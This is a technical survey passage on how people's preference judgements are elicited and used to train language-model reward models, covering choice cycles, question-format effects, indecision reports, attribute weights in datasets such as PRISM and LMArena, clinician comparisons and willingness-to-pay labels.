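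These experiments show that cycles can occur, not that they are common, because Tversky selected the participants and the options to produce them. When 36 other students saw the original gambles, 13 met the screening criterion, but only 6 did when the gaps in probability were twice as wide.

Later researchers also dispute the evidence. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) report that researchers still disputed Tversky's conclusion, because his statistical tests made no allowance for true orders of preference that differ from one participant to the next. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider the data and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of cycles. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any rule of the type Tversky used.

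The choices a person makes most often between pairs of options can form a cycle even if they have a consistent order in mind each time. Someone who switches equally often between the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If this explains a cycle, a developer still has no fixed weights to find, because the person's priorities change between choices.

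### Different questions, different trade-offs

Trade-offs can also change while the options stay the same. In a matching task, people see two options with one value missing and fill in the value that would make the options equally attractive. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988, reprinted 2012) found that people give the more prominent attribute more weight when they choose than when they match.

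For example, an annotator might say that an answer with honesty 5 and fluency 2 is exactly as good as one with honesty 3 and fluency 4. This implies that a point of honesty is worth one point of fluency to them. If the second answer's fluency were 5, they should therefore prefer it. But if they consider honesty most important, they might still choose the first answer, which implies that a point of honesty is worth more than 1.5 points of fluency.

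The measuring-rod procedure in conjoint measurement uses only matching judgements, whereas annotators choose between options. The two methods may give different trade-off rates, even for the same person.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared more kinds of question. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or judged the strength of their preference than when they matched options or gave them money values. Ratings fell in between. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer may therefore not remove this tendency. The tendency may also explain part of the gap Whitfill and Slocum found between the scores they inferred from choices and the amounts people said they would pay.

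*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the shift to the purpose of the task. Choosing requires people to find a difference between the options, and the prominent attribute supplies one, whereas matching requires them to make the options equal. The paper defines "prominent" as most important or most salient, so the effect on chatbot labels could favour honesty if annotators have honesty in mind, or fluency if they notice that first.

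Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, found that preferences can reverse when people judge options separately instead of together. In one study, 116 students imagined buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Students who saw only one offered about $24 on average if it was the smaller dictionary and $20 if it was the larger. The difference between those averages could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

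Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but everyone recognises a torn cover. In a second study, 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the relevant language; the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students said they understood what the grades meant much better than what the number of programs meant. When students saw only one candidate, the programmer with better grades received higher offers. When they saw both, the more experienced one received slightly higher offers, though that difference was not significant by itself (p = 0.1). A later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) explains many similar reversals in the same way.

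Annotators usually compare two answers, whereas most chatbot users see one. Labels may therefore give extra weight to attributes that are hard to judge from a single answer. That could be an advantage. Someone who reads only the fluent answer about the bridge has little reason to doubt the date 1874, but an annotator who also sees an answer that expresses uncertainty has reason to check it. Comparison may also mislead annotators by drawing their attention to a difference in length or tone that no user would have noticed.

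### Are preferences found or made?

On the "constructive" view of preference, people often do not have a trade-off rate to look up when someone asks. They work out a preference during the task, using the options, the response format and whatever comes to mind. In a report on a later research project, Tversky wrote that perhaps the main observation supporting this view is that people's choices depend on how researchers ask.

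If an annotator has a fixed trade-off rate that pairwise labels fail to reveal, better questions could uncover it. If annotators instead construct the rate as they answer, choosing and matching may produce different rates, and more data of both kinds would only measure the difference more precisely. The developer would then have to decide which kind of judgement should guide the model. Asking people directly what they value does not avoid the problem, because their stated priorities can differ from those revealed by their choices. The PRISM dataset of chatbot conversations makes it possible to compare the two.

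The experiments used options that were better on one attribute and worse on another, where a small change in how people weight the attributes can change which option they choose. The results therefore do not show that people make up all their preferences on the spot. But comparisons between such options are the ones that reveal trade-offs, so the most informative labels are also the most susceptible to these effects.

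### A test on language model answers

*Peering Through Preferences* compared separate ratings of chatbot answers with side-by-side verdicts, in an early test of whether the form of the question affects people's judgements. Annotators rated answers by the model Alpaca-7B from 1 to 7 and, when comparing two answers, could call them equal.

The verdicts differed in 59.4% of 500 pairs for people and in 58% of about 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps the two percentages.) The results for people break down as follows.

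| Ratings and comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from ties, which are common when people rate answers on a seven-point scale. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Some of that is ordinary disagreement. Agreement between a fourth annotator and the majority of three others using the same format was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one of the two verdicts was a tie. The inconsistent pairs also tended to be close in quality, where noise matters most. The headline figure therefore greatly overestimates how often the format changes someone's priorities.

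Some signs suggested a real shift, though. For one pair, annotators making comparisons preferred a dense answer to a dull one, while those giving ratings marked the dense answer down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often people judged the selected answer better than one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model raised this win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model gained 5.0. A developer who evaluates a model with the same kind of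 question it was trained on may therefore overestimate how much it has improved.

### One person with several priorities

People may also find a comparison difficult because they care about several things and have no settled way to rank them. Flanigan and Si, in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with its own authority and weight. For a given pair, the weighted evidence for the first answer adds up to $s^+$, and the evidence for the second adds up separately to $s^-$. Two quantities then describe the person's state:

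$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-.$$

The total $r$ measures how much the choice matters to the person's priorities, and $\kappa$ measures how far the evidence favours one side. If $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$, the person is indifferent. If $r$ is high enough but $|\kappa|$ is less than $\tau_\kappa r$, the person is conflicted. Otherwise they have a clear preference.

In the example below, honesty has a weight of 0.6 and fluency 0.4, and both have a threshold of 0.25. The largest possible lead on an attribute is 1.

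| First answer's lead in honesty | Lead in fluency | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $r$ | $\kappa$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.38 | Prefers the first |
| 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.02 | Conflicted |
| 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Indifferent |

A Bradley–Terry model uses only $\kappa$, so it predicts the same choice probabilities for the last two pairs. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and its close relatives are the special case in which both thresholds are zero and every priority can be applied to each case on its own.

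Interviews suggest that people often feel conflicted when making hard moral choices. Flanigan and Si examined 20 transcripts from an earlier study in which people decided who should receive a kidney, with three comparisons per transcript. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed some sign of indecision, such as hedging, reversing themselves or saying that the choice was difficult, and eight did so in at least two comparisons. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent and another who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Most comparisons of chatbot answers have lower stakes, so indecision may be less common there.

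### Priorities about the model as a whole

Some priorities concern how a system behaves across many cases. Someone may want a chatbot to treat political parties alike, or to vary its phrasing from one answer to the next. People have little opportunity to express such priorities when they compare two answers to one prompt. Overuse of the phrase "rather than", for example, may not be apparent from a single pair of answers.

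Flanigan and Si show how such a priority can disappear completely. Suppose a system has to allocate two goods, one at a time, between Ann and Ben. An egalitarian assigns a value of 1 to any rule that gives them one each and 0 to any rule that gives both to one person. The egalitarian therefore wants the first good to go to Ann if Ben will get the second, and to Ben if Ann will. A question about who should get the first good doesn't specify who will get the second, so the two possibilities cancel out.

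Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way in every comparison, the responses do not identify its weight. Any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits them equally well. Suppose a person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favouring their relative Ann a weight of 0.1. Their answers will lean towards Ann in both comparisons, and a learner that takes each case separately will give her both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.10, while one good each would be worth 0.95.

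When a priority does not cancel out exactly, a learner can infer the wrong one. Someone who wants Ann to receive slightly more than half of all goods will lean slightly towards Ann in each comparison. A learner could fit those answers perfectly with a rule that always gives the goods to Ann.

The proof assumes that people treat equally all the ways the system might behave elsewhere. Real annotators may have particular behaviour in mind. Someone who has just read 50 answers containing the same phrase may rate the next answer lower for using it, and their labels would then partly reflect the wider priority. How much they reflect it would depend on which answers the annotator happened to read beforehand. It would be more reliable to describe the system's other behaviour in the question, or to ask about that behaviour directly.

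### When people have to choose anyway

To study the effect of forced choices, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates with five known features. The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people followed that model when they had a clear preference. When they were conflicted or indifferent, some tossed a coin, others went by the most important priority on which one candidate was clearly better, and others picked the candidate most like themselves.

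| How people settled hard choices | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Using the most important clear priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the value lost by following the learned weights, as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest loss on any decision, as a share of the largest possible gap. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Quite inaccurate weights can therefore lead to good decisions in ordinary cases but very bad ones in rare cases.

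When people relied on their most important priority, the learner overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 sets of true weights, by 0.13 on average. This resembles the prominence effect, in which the main attribute has more influence when people choose between two options than when they adjust one to match the other in value.

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2, was as follows.

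| What the learner received | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Choices and reports of indecision | 0.014 |
| Forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly | 0.16 |
| Choices only, with undecided cases discarded | 0.34 |

The learner that used indecision reports got its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. These reports helped because they are close to the ties used in conjoint measurement. A choice limits the weights from one side, whereas a report of conflict shows that the evidence is nearly balanced, which limits them from both sides. Distinguishing conflict from indifference made almost no further difference to learning speed, although a developer might still want to know which one people felt.

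Discarding undecided cases did worst partly because those cases are not a random sample, so the remaining data contain too few of the close trade-offs that would determine the weights.

The size of the improvement depends on favourable assumptions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, whereas real annotators might report indecision to avoid effort. The learner also chose each question to be as informative as possible and knew how every candidate scored on every feature. When indecision was most widespread, the idealised forced choices worked better.

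### Four responses instead of two

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask what can be learned from reports of incomparability when nobody has scored the attributes. A person compares two sequences of actions and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The same four options could be used to compare two chatbot answers.

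With two attributes, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first answer's leads, measured in value to the person. Each response gets a score:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{first is better:}\quad & (\delta_1+\delta_2)/2\\
\text{second is better:}\quad & -(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2\\
\text{equally good:}\quad & \alpha\\
\text{incomparable:}\quad & \gamma\,|\delta_1-\delta_2|/\sqrt{2}+\beta
\end{aligned}
$$

The probability of a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person calls answers equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive they are to conflict. Without the last two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the probabilities when $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.57$.

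| Leads on the two attributes | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| (4, −3) | 8% | 3% | 8% | 81% |

If the first attribute is honesty and the second is fluency, the pair (4, −3) resembles the two bridge answers. A forced choice would favour the honest answer 73% of the time but would not show the conflict between honesty and fluency.

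Even knowing these probabilities exactly does not fully reveal the attributes. The responses depend only on the sum of the leads and the distance between them. With two attributes, these determine the two leads but not which attribute each belongs to. The scale is also unknown, because doubling the distance between the leads and halving $\gamma$ would produce the same responses.

With three attributes, the ambiguity is much greater. The leads (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and almost exactly the same spread, so they produce the same responses. Yet in the first, one attribute conflicts with both of the others, while in the second, the third attribute plays no part. Drago and colleagues prove that, for three or more attributes, infinitely many sets of attribute values fit the data equally well. A developer could rotate all the values together in a way that preserves every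 sum and spread, so labelling more pairs would not resolve the ambiguity.

The sum of the attribute values remains identified, up to a constant, so the model can still learn which answer is better overall. The missing information is about the separate attributes, and a developer would need it to change the balance between them later. Drago and colleagues can guarantee that some weight changes lead to Pareto-optimal behaviour, but the guarantees weaken with three attributes and become vacuous with more than three. They conjecture that four responses are inherently too few to identify many attributes.

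The method also needs more varied data than ordinary pairwise comparison does. If each option has $k$ measured features, identifying a Bradley–Terry reward requires at least $k$ suitably varied comparisons, while the four-response model requires at least $k(k+1)/2$. With 100 features, the minimum rises from 100 to 5,050. Training is also harder because it can stop at a solution that is not the best fit.

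Flanigan and Si's learner did well because it was given the attribute scores and had to estimate only the weights, whereas Drago and colleagues' learner has to estimate both. An "incomparable" button can therefore help a developer weigh known attributes, but with three or more attributes it does not replace recording what those attributes are.

### Can people compare values that share no scale?

Some writers on alignment defend overall comparisons using the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between incommensurable values and incomparable options. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them both, while two options are incomparable if no positive relation of value, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them for the purpose at hand. For example, justice and mercy may have no common unit, but a policy of proportionate punishment can clearly do more for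 a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to issue a parking ticket.

Applied to chatbots, the argument is that annotators should judge whole answers against a broader purpose, for example by asking which answer is better for humanity. On this view, developers should not score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then add the scores, because the two share no scale. Even without a shared scale, refusing to explain how to build a bomb can be better for humanity than explaining it.

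This is a good reason to doubt that one fixed set of weights describes every judgement, but training still requires trade-offs. A model in use has to answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and each of these gives up something. If developers train it on overall judgements, a reward model has to reduce those judgements to one number per answer, and the resulting behaviour will favour one value over another in cases that no annotator judged. The trade-off may vary from prompt to prompt.

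## Which attributes drive the choices in real preference datasets?

Researchers can score the answers in an existing dataset on their attributes and test which scores predict the winner. Five studies from 2026 either do this or use options whose attributes are already known. They cover chatbot conversations, clinical advice and choices between kidney patients. In these studies, the labels carry a good deal of information about attributes, but the results depend heavily on how researchers measure each attribute.

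### Finding attributes without naming them first

Researchers usually begin with a list of attributes they think are important, so they can miss one that nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead use an algorithm to find how answers differ, then test whether annotators cared about those differences. They take each dataset through these steps:

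1. Convert each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Subtract the second answer's list from the first's. The result encodes how the two answers differ, but in a form no human can read.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a few features, on these differences. It learns 32 features and uses about four of them for a typical pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
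3. Show a language model five pairs with large values for a feature and ask it to describe the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model then reads 300 new pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. Keep the description only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values.
4. Fit a logistic regression of the labels on each feature, controlling for length:

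$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning at a fixed $\ell$.

The first three steps find, without using the labels, what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, which are the features that vary between the two answers in a pair. The last step uses the labels to find expressed preferences, which are the features that predict the winner. If both answers in every pair admitted uncertainty, no number of labels could show whether annotators value that. Separating the weights of two attributes requires that they not only vary but vary independently (the rank condition).

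The preferences a dataset can measure depend on how the developer generates the answers. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to talk with a chatbot about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to write four answers with "diverse values", and they differ mostly in content. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

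### What annotators preferred in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment, PRISM, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tülu 3 mixture. The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when it shows the feature more than the other answer does.

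| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
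| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused harmful requests, while LMArena's voters disliked refusals more than any other attribute the method found. Developers often train on several datasets at once, and mixing these two would give the model contradictory labels. The HH-RLHF result on uncertainty is also worrying if we want annotators to prefer the honest answer about the bridge.

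These figures are not attribute weights. Movva and colleagues fit each feature separately, so a figure can include the effect of other features that tend to accompany it. They also note that the features may not cause the choices. For example, hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the sustainability result, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize it where it is relevant.

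The 32 features together predict labels fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A reward model with 3 billion parameters that read the full text reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. In 5,000 Community Alignment pairs with annotators' written reasons, at least one of the features active in the pair matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

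The analysis provides little evidence about factual accuracy, however, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They did this partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. An embedding of the fluent bridge answer would show that it gives a date, but probably not that the date is false.

An experiment on LMArena gives firmer evidence of what a reward model learns from such labels. Movva and colleagues used a feature that identifies pairs in which one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Performance on other abilities, including mathematics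 and instruction following, did not change significantly.

Because the researchers changed only the labels, the experiment shows that a small, identifiable set of votes largely caused the original reward model to score unsafe answers above safe ones. It doesn't explain why people voted that way. Dislike of being refused is only part of the reason, since voters also favoured sexual content in pairs where neither answer was a refusal.

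### Longer answers and lists

Length is the hardest attribute to interpret, because people may reward length itself or the qualities that usually come with it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines length in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers by 21 models. The ratings run from 1 to 100, so they contain more information than pairwise labels. The study computes twelve features from the text of each answer and compares answers that the same person rated for the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

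| Feature | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect, although the survey that participants completed beforehand had not asked about it. The effect was smaller (1.84 points) but still clear in later turns of the conversation, where both answers came from the same model.

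Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. There are at least two possible explanations: longer answers may contain more information, or length may make an answer look well informed whether or not it is. Observational data can't separate the two. Researchers who don't correct for length may mistake a preference for long answers for a preference for informative ones. But correcting for length, as in Movva and colleagues' regressions, may lead them to underestimate how much people value information if the longer answers are also more informative.

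Longer answers do not always win either. *JudgeProfile* finds that the more verbose answer is the recorded winner 79% of the time in Nectar, whose labels come from an AI model, but 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. A reward model trained on one dataset would therefore learn a preference about length that the other contradicts.

People also differ in the formatting they prefer. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

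### What people say they value and what they reward

PRISM's participants rated the importance of seven attributes before seeing any answers: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity and agreement with their own values. Helpfulness, factuality and fluency averaged between 87 and 90 out of 100. Scores this high give little information about trade-offs, so Chen and colleagues looked at which attributes each person rated above or below their own average. They then tested whether people who placed an attribute higher by this measure also rewarded it more when they rated answers.

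They measured the attributes of the answers in three ways:

| Measure of the attribute | How much more people rewarded it if they gave it higher priority |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match the attribute | 0.00 points |
| A mix of all twelve text features, weighted to match people's perceptions | 0.33 points |
| Other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 points |

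With the first measure, people's stated priorities appear to have nothing to do with what they reward. With the third, the two are clearly related. (The middle result was not statistically distinguishable from either of the others.)

The first measure used a poor stand-in for factuality. It counted numbers and capitalised words, and this count had almost no relationship with how factual people thought an answer was. Adding the invented date 1874 to the bridge answer would raise its factuality score. When a study finds that people ignore an attribute they claim to value, the cause may be a bad measure.

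The third measure also has weaknesses. It describes the model that wrote the answer rather than the answer itself, and a model that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others (the average correlation was 0.92). People might therefore have been favoring models that were good overall. Chen and colleagues checked this by removing what the scores on all seven attributes had in common. The relationship weakened to 0.29 points but remained significant, and it disappeared when they paired each stated priority with opinions about a different attribute. Particular priorities therefore do seem to have some link to particular attributes, though opinions of a model are an imprecise way to measure it.

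People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict this difference.

However, knowing about the individual barely helped to predict choices. A model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers. Adding personal information, such as stated priorities, written feedback or previous ratings, improved that accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model without personal information improved it by 1.11 percentage points.

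Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people place on length varies, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal. But the typical participant had only six conversations, and estimates of a person's weights from each half of those conversations were almost unrelated. More conversations per person could make the estimates more consistent.

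### When the annotators are clinicians

Crowdworkers may overlook errors that an expert would catch. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 clinicians make 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from 13 models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

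Their analysis of individual votes uses the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings. They report that the preferred answer was no better than the other answer on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes, and no better on accuracy in 39.0%. Those figures include ties, which the next table shows separately.

| The clinician's score for the preferred answer was | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than its rival's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
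| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When the two answers' scores differed, clinicians preferred the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. Ties aren't evidence that clinicians ignored safety, because when both answers are safe, the choice has to depend on something else. These votes therefore followed the safety ratings much more closely than the paper's title suggests. However, the same clinician gave both the vote and the scores, and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

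Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different groups of attributes explain the votes. They used a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for one that predicts perfectly.

| Attributes in the model | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusal and advice to seek further care | 0.0002 |
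| All of these | 0.731 |

They call the second group "surface" features and conclude that these outweigh safety. The difference is small, and the label is questionable because clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves. An answer that leaves out a warning sign is incomplete and could harm a patient.

The two main groups also overlap, with each explaining most of what the other explains. If they were independent, their combined value would be far higher than 0.731. Adding everything else to the safety ratings raises the figure by 0.18, and adding it to the surface features raises the figure by 0.14. When an answer was both accurate and clear, we can't tell from the votes alone which quality led clinicians to choose it.

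The warning about safety is better supported when whole models are compared. A vote shows which of two answers is better, but both may be dangerous. GPT-OSS 120B, the model clinicians preferred most often, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred. Even this comparison is rough, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Some handled many heart tracings, and 35% to 53% of their ratings on those were failures.

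### Agreeing about attributes and disagreeing about winners

*JudgeProfile* uses language models as annotators to test whether they disagree about winners because they perceive attributes differently or because they weigh them differently. The researchers gave 21 models 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources. Each model picked an overall winner for each pair and separately judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes.

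When two models disagreed about which response was better, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute judgements compared. In one example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two plans for a home workout. All 19 rated the second plan as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgement on insight rated the first as more insightful. The models apparently disagreed because they gave different weight to each quality.

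The 85.9% figure overstates the consensus, because the comparison excluded uncertain judgements. The researchers asked each attribute question twice, once with the answers in each order, and kept a judgement only if it stayed the same. When two models disagreed about the winner, both had a consistent judgement on only about 22% of the attributes. The figure also excludes two models with a strong bias towards one position. Without the consistency filter, models agreed about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5% and 76.7%). The researchers also screened the pairs beforehand using one model's consistent judgements.

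Agreement was weakest on some of the attributes that matter most. Across all 21 models, when two models chose different winners, they agreed about verbosity 92% of the time but about factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On questions of fact, then, much of the disagreement may come from different perceptions, which changing the attribute weights would not resolve.

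The evidence from people is limited. Seven raters agreed on 92% of attribute judgements and 62% of winners, but they saw only 23 hand-picked cases, with two or three attributes each. They also chose the winner first, which may have influenced their other answers.

Attribute scores for text are always open to some doubt. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using short patient descriptions that state the attributes outright. People and language models decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In nine of the first 14 cases, the patients differed in only one attribute. Most models agreed with the human majority that a younger patient or a lighter drinker should come first, though several disagreed with it about patients who had more dependents.

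The models differed more from people when attributes conflicted. In a second experiment, 289 people compared eight patients, who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age before drinking, but many models did the reverse. Some models chose by a single attribute. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the one who drank less. People were more flexible and sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank often and had skin cancer in remission.

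A developer who tested only one attribute at a time would have missed most of this, and one who looked only at overall agreement might have missed it too. The eight patients form 28 pairs, but only nine involve a trade-off. In the other 19, one patient is at least as well placed as the other on every attribute.

The cases are much simpler than real kidney allocation, the participants were mostly Western, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact priorities may not carry over to newer models or other questions. But the study shows that agreement on each attribute separately does not guarantee agreement on how to weigh them.

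### Can the weights be recovered from the labels?

Two of these studies show that priorities can be learned to some extent from winner-loser labels when the attributes are known, so the labels must contain some information about trade-offs.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, without their reasons or the strength of their preferences. They then tested the models on ten further choices by each person. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% accuracy to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices also reached about 77%, so most of what the language model learned seems to have come from the labels themselves. In a version that let people toss a coin when undecided, the fine-tuned models still missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people did so.

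*JudgeProfile* shows something similar for text. The researchers fitted 87 attribute weights to each model's overall choices, then refitted them on separate halves of the data. Each model's weights were nearly the same each time, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while weights for different models had an average correlation of only 0.61. The labels therefore contained enough information to distinguish the models' apparent priorities.

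The researchers also changed models' verdicts by keeping their attribute judgements fixed and fitting new attribute weights to the recorded winners in each source. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the recorded winners rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. With 256 labels per source, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four models tested with both methods, but fine-tuning worked better for three of them when all the available labels were used.

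These results show that pairwise labels reveal something about attribute weights, but not that the fitted weights are correct. Many of the 87 attributes overlap, such as depth, detail and elaboration, and the fitting method penalizes large weights. When two attributes always move together, this penalty splits their combined weight equally. In the earlier example, where honesty and instruction following had a combined weight of 0.9, each would get about 0.45. Every new sample of similar pairs would produce the same split, even if the annotator's true weights were 0.6 and 0.3.

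## What else can annotators be asked, and does it improve training?

An annotator who has chosen between two answers usually knows more about them than which is better. The table shows what a developer would receive, in several formats, from one annotator's hypothetical judgements of the two bridge answers. One answer is honest but clumsy, and the other is fluent but gives an invented date.

| Format | Record |
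|---|---|
| Pairwise label | The honest answer wins |
| Willingness to pay | The honest answer is worth £2.10 more |
| Graded strength | The honest answer is "much better" |
| Attribute ratings | Honesty 5 and fluency 2, against 1 and 5 |
| Feature-level questions | The honest answer wins on honesty and loses on fluency; honesty decided it |
| Comparison across prompts | The honest answer about the bridge is better than a certain thank-you letter |

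Best-of-three choices, quality thresholds and reports of indecision are further options, and each removes a different ambiguity.

### A price for each improvement

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements on prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They published the results as the CardinalPrefs dataset. The labellers reported informally that naming an amount added 6% to 10% to the time per pair. They gave one of the larger amounts, 6.34, to a pair in which one answer explained common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. They gave 0.13 to a pair of accurate explanations of "nuclear family", one more formal than the other.

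The loss for one pair becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-v\big)^2,$$

where $v$ is the stated amount. A Bradley–Terry model can always reduce its loss on a pair by widening the winner's lead. This loss also penalises a lead that is too wide. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate amounts for every pair, training finds the most preferred model, which pairwise labels cannot guarantee. For DPO, they replace each score with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio, as usual.

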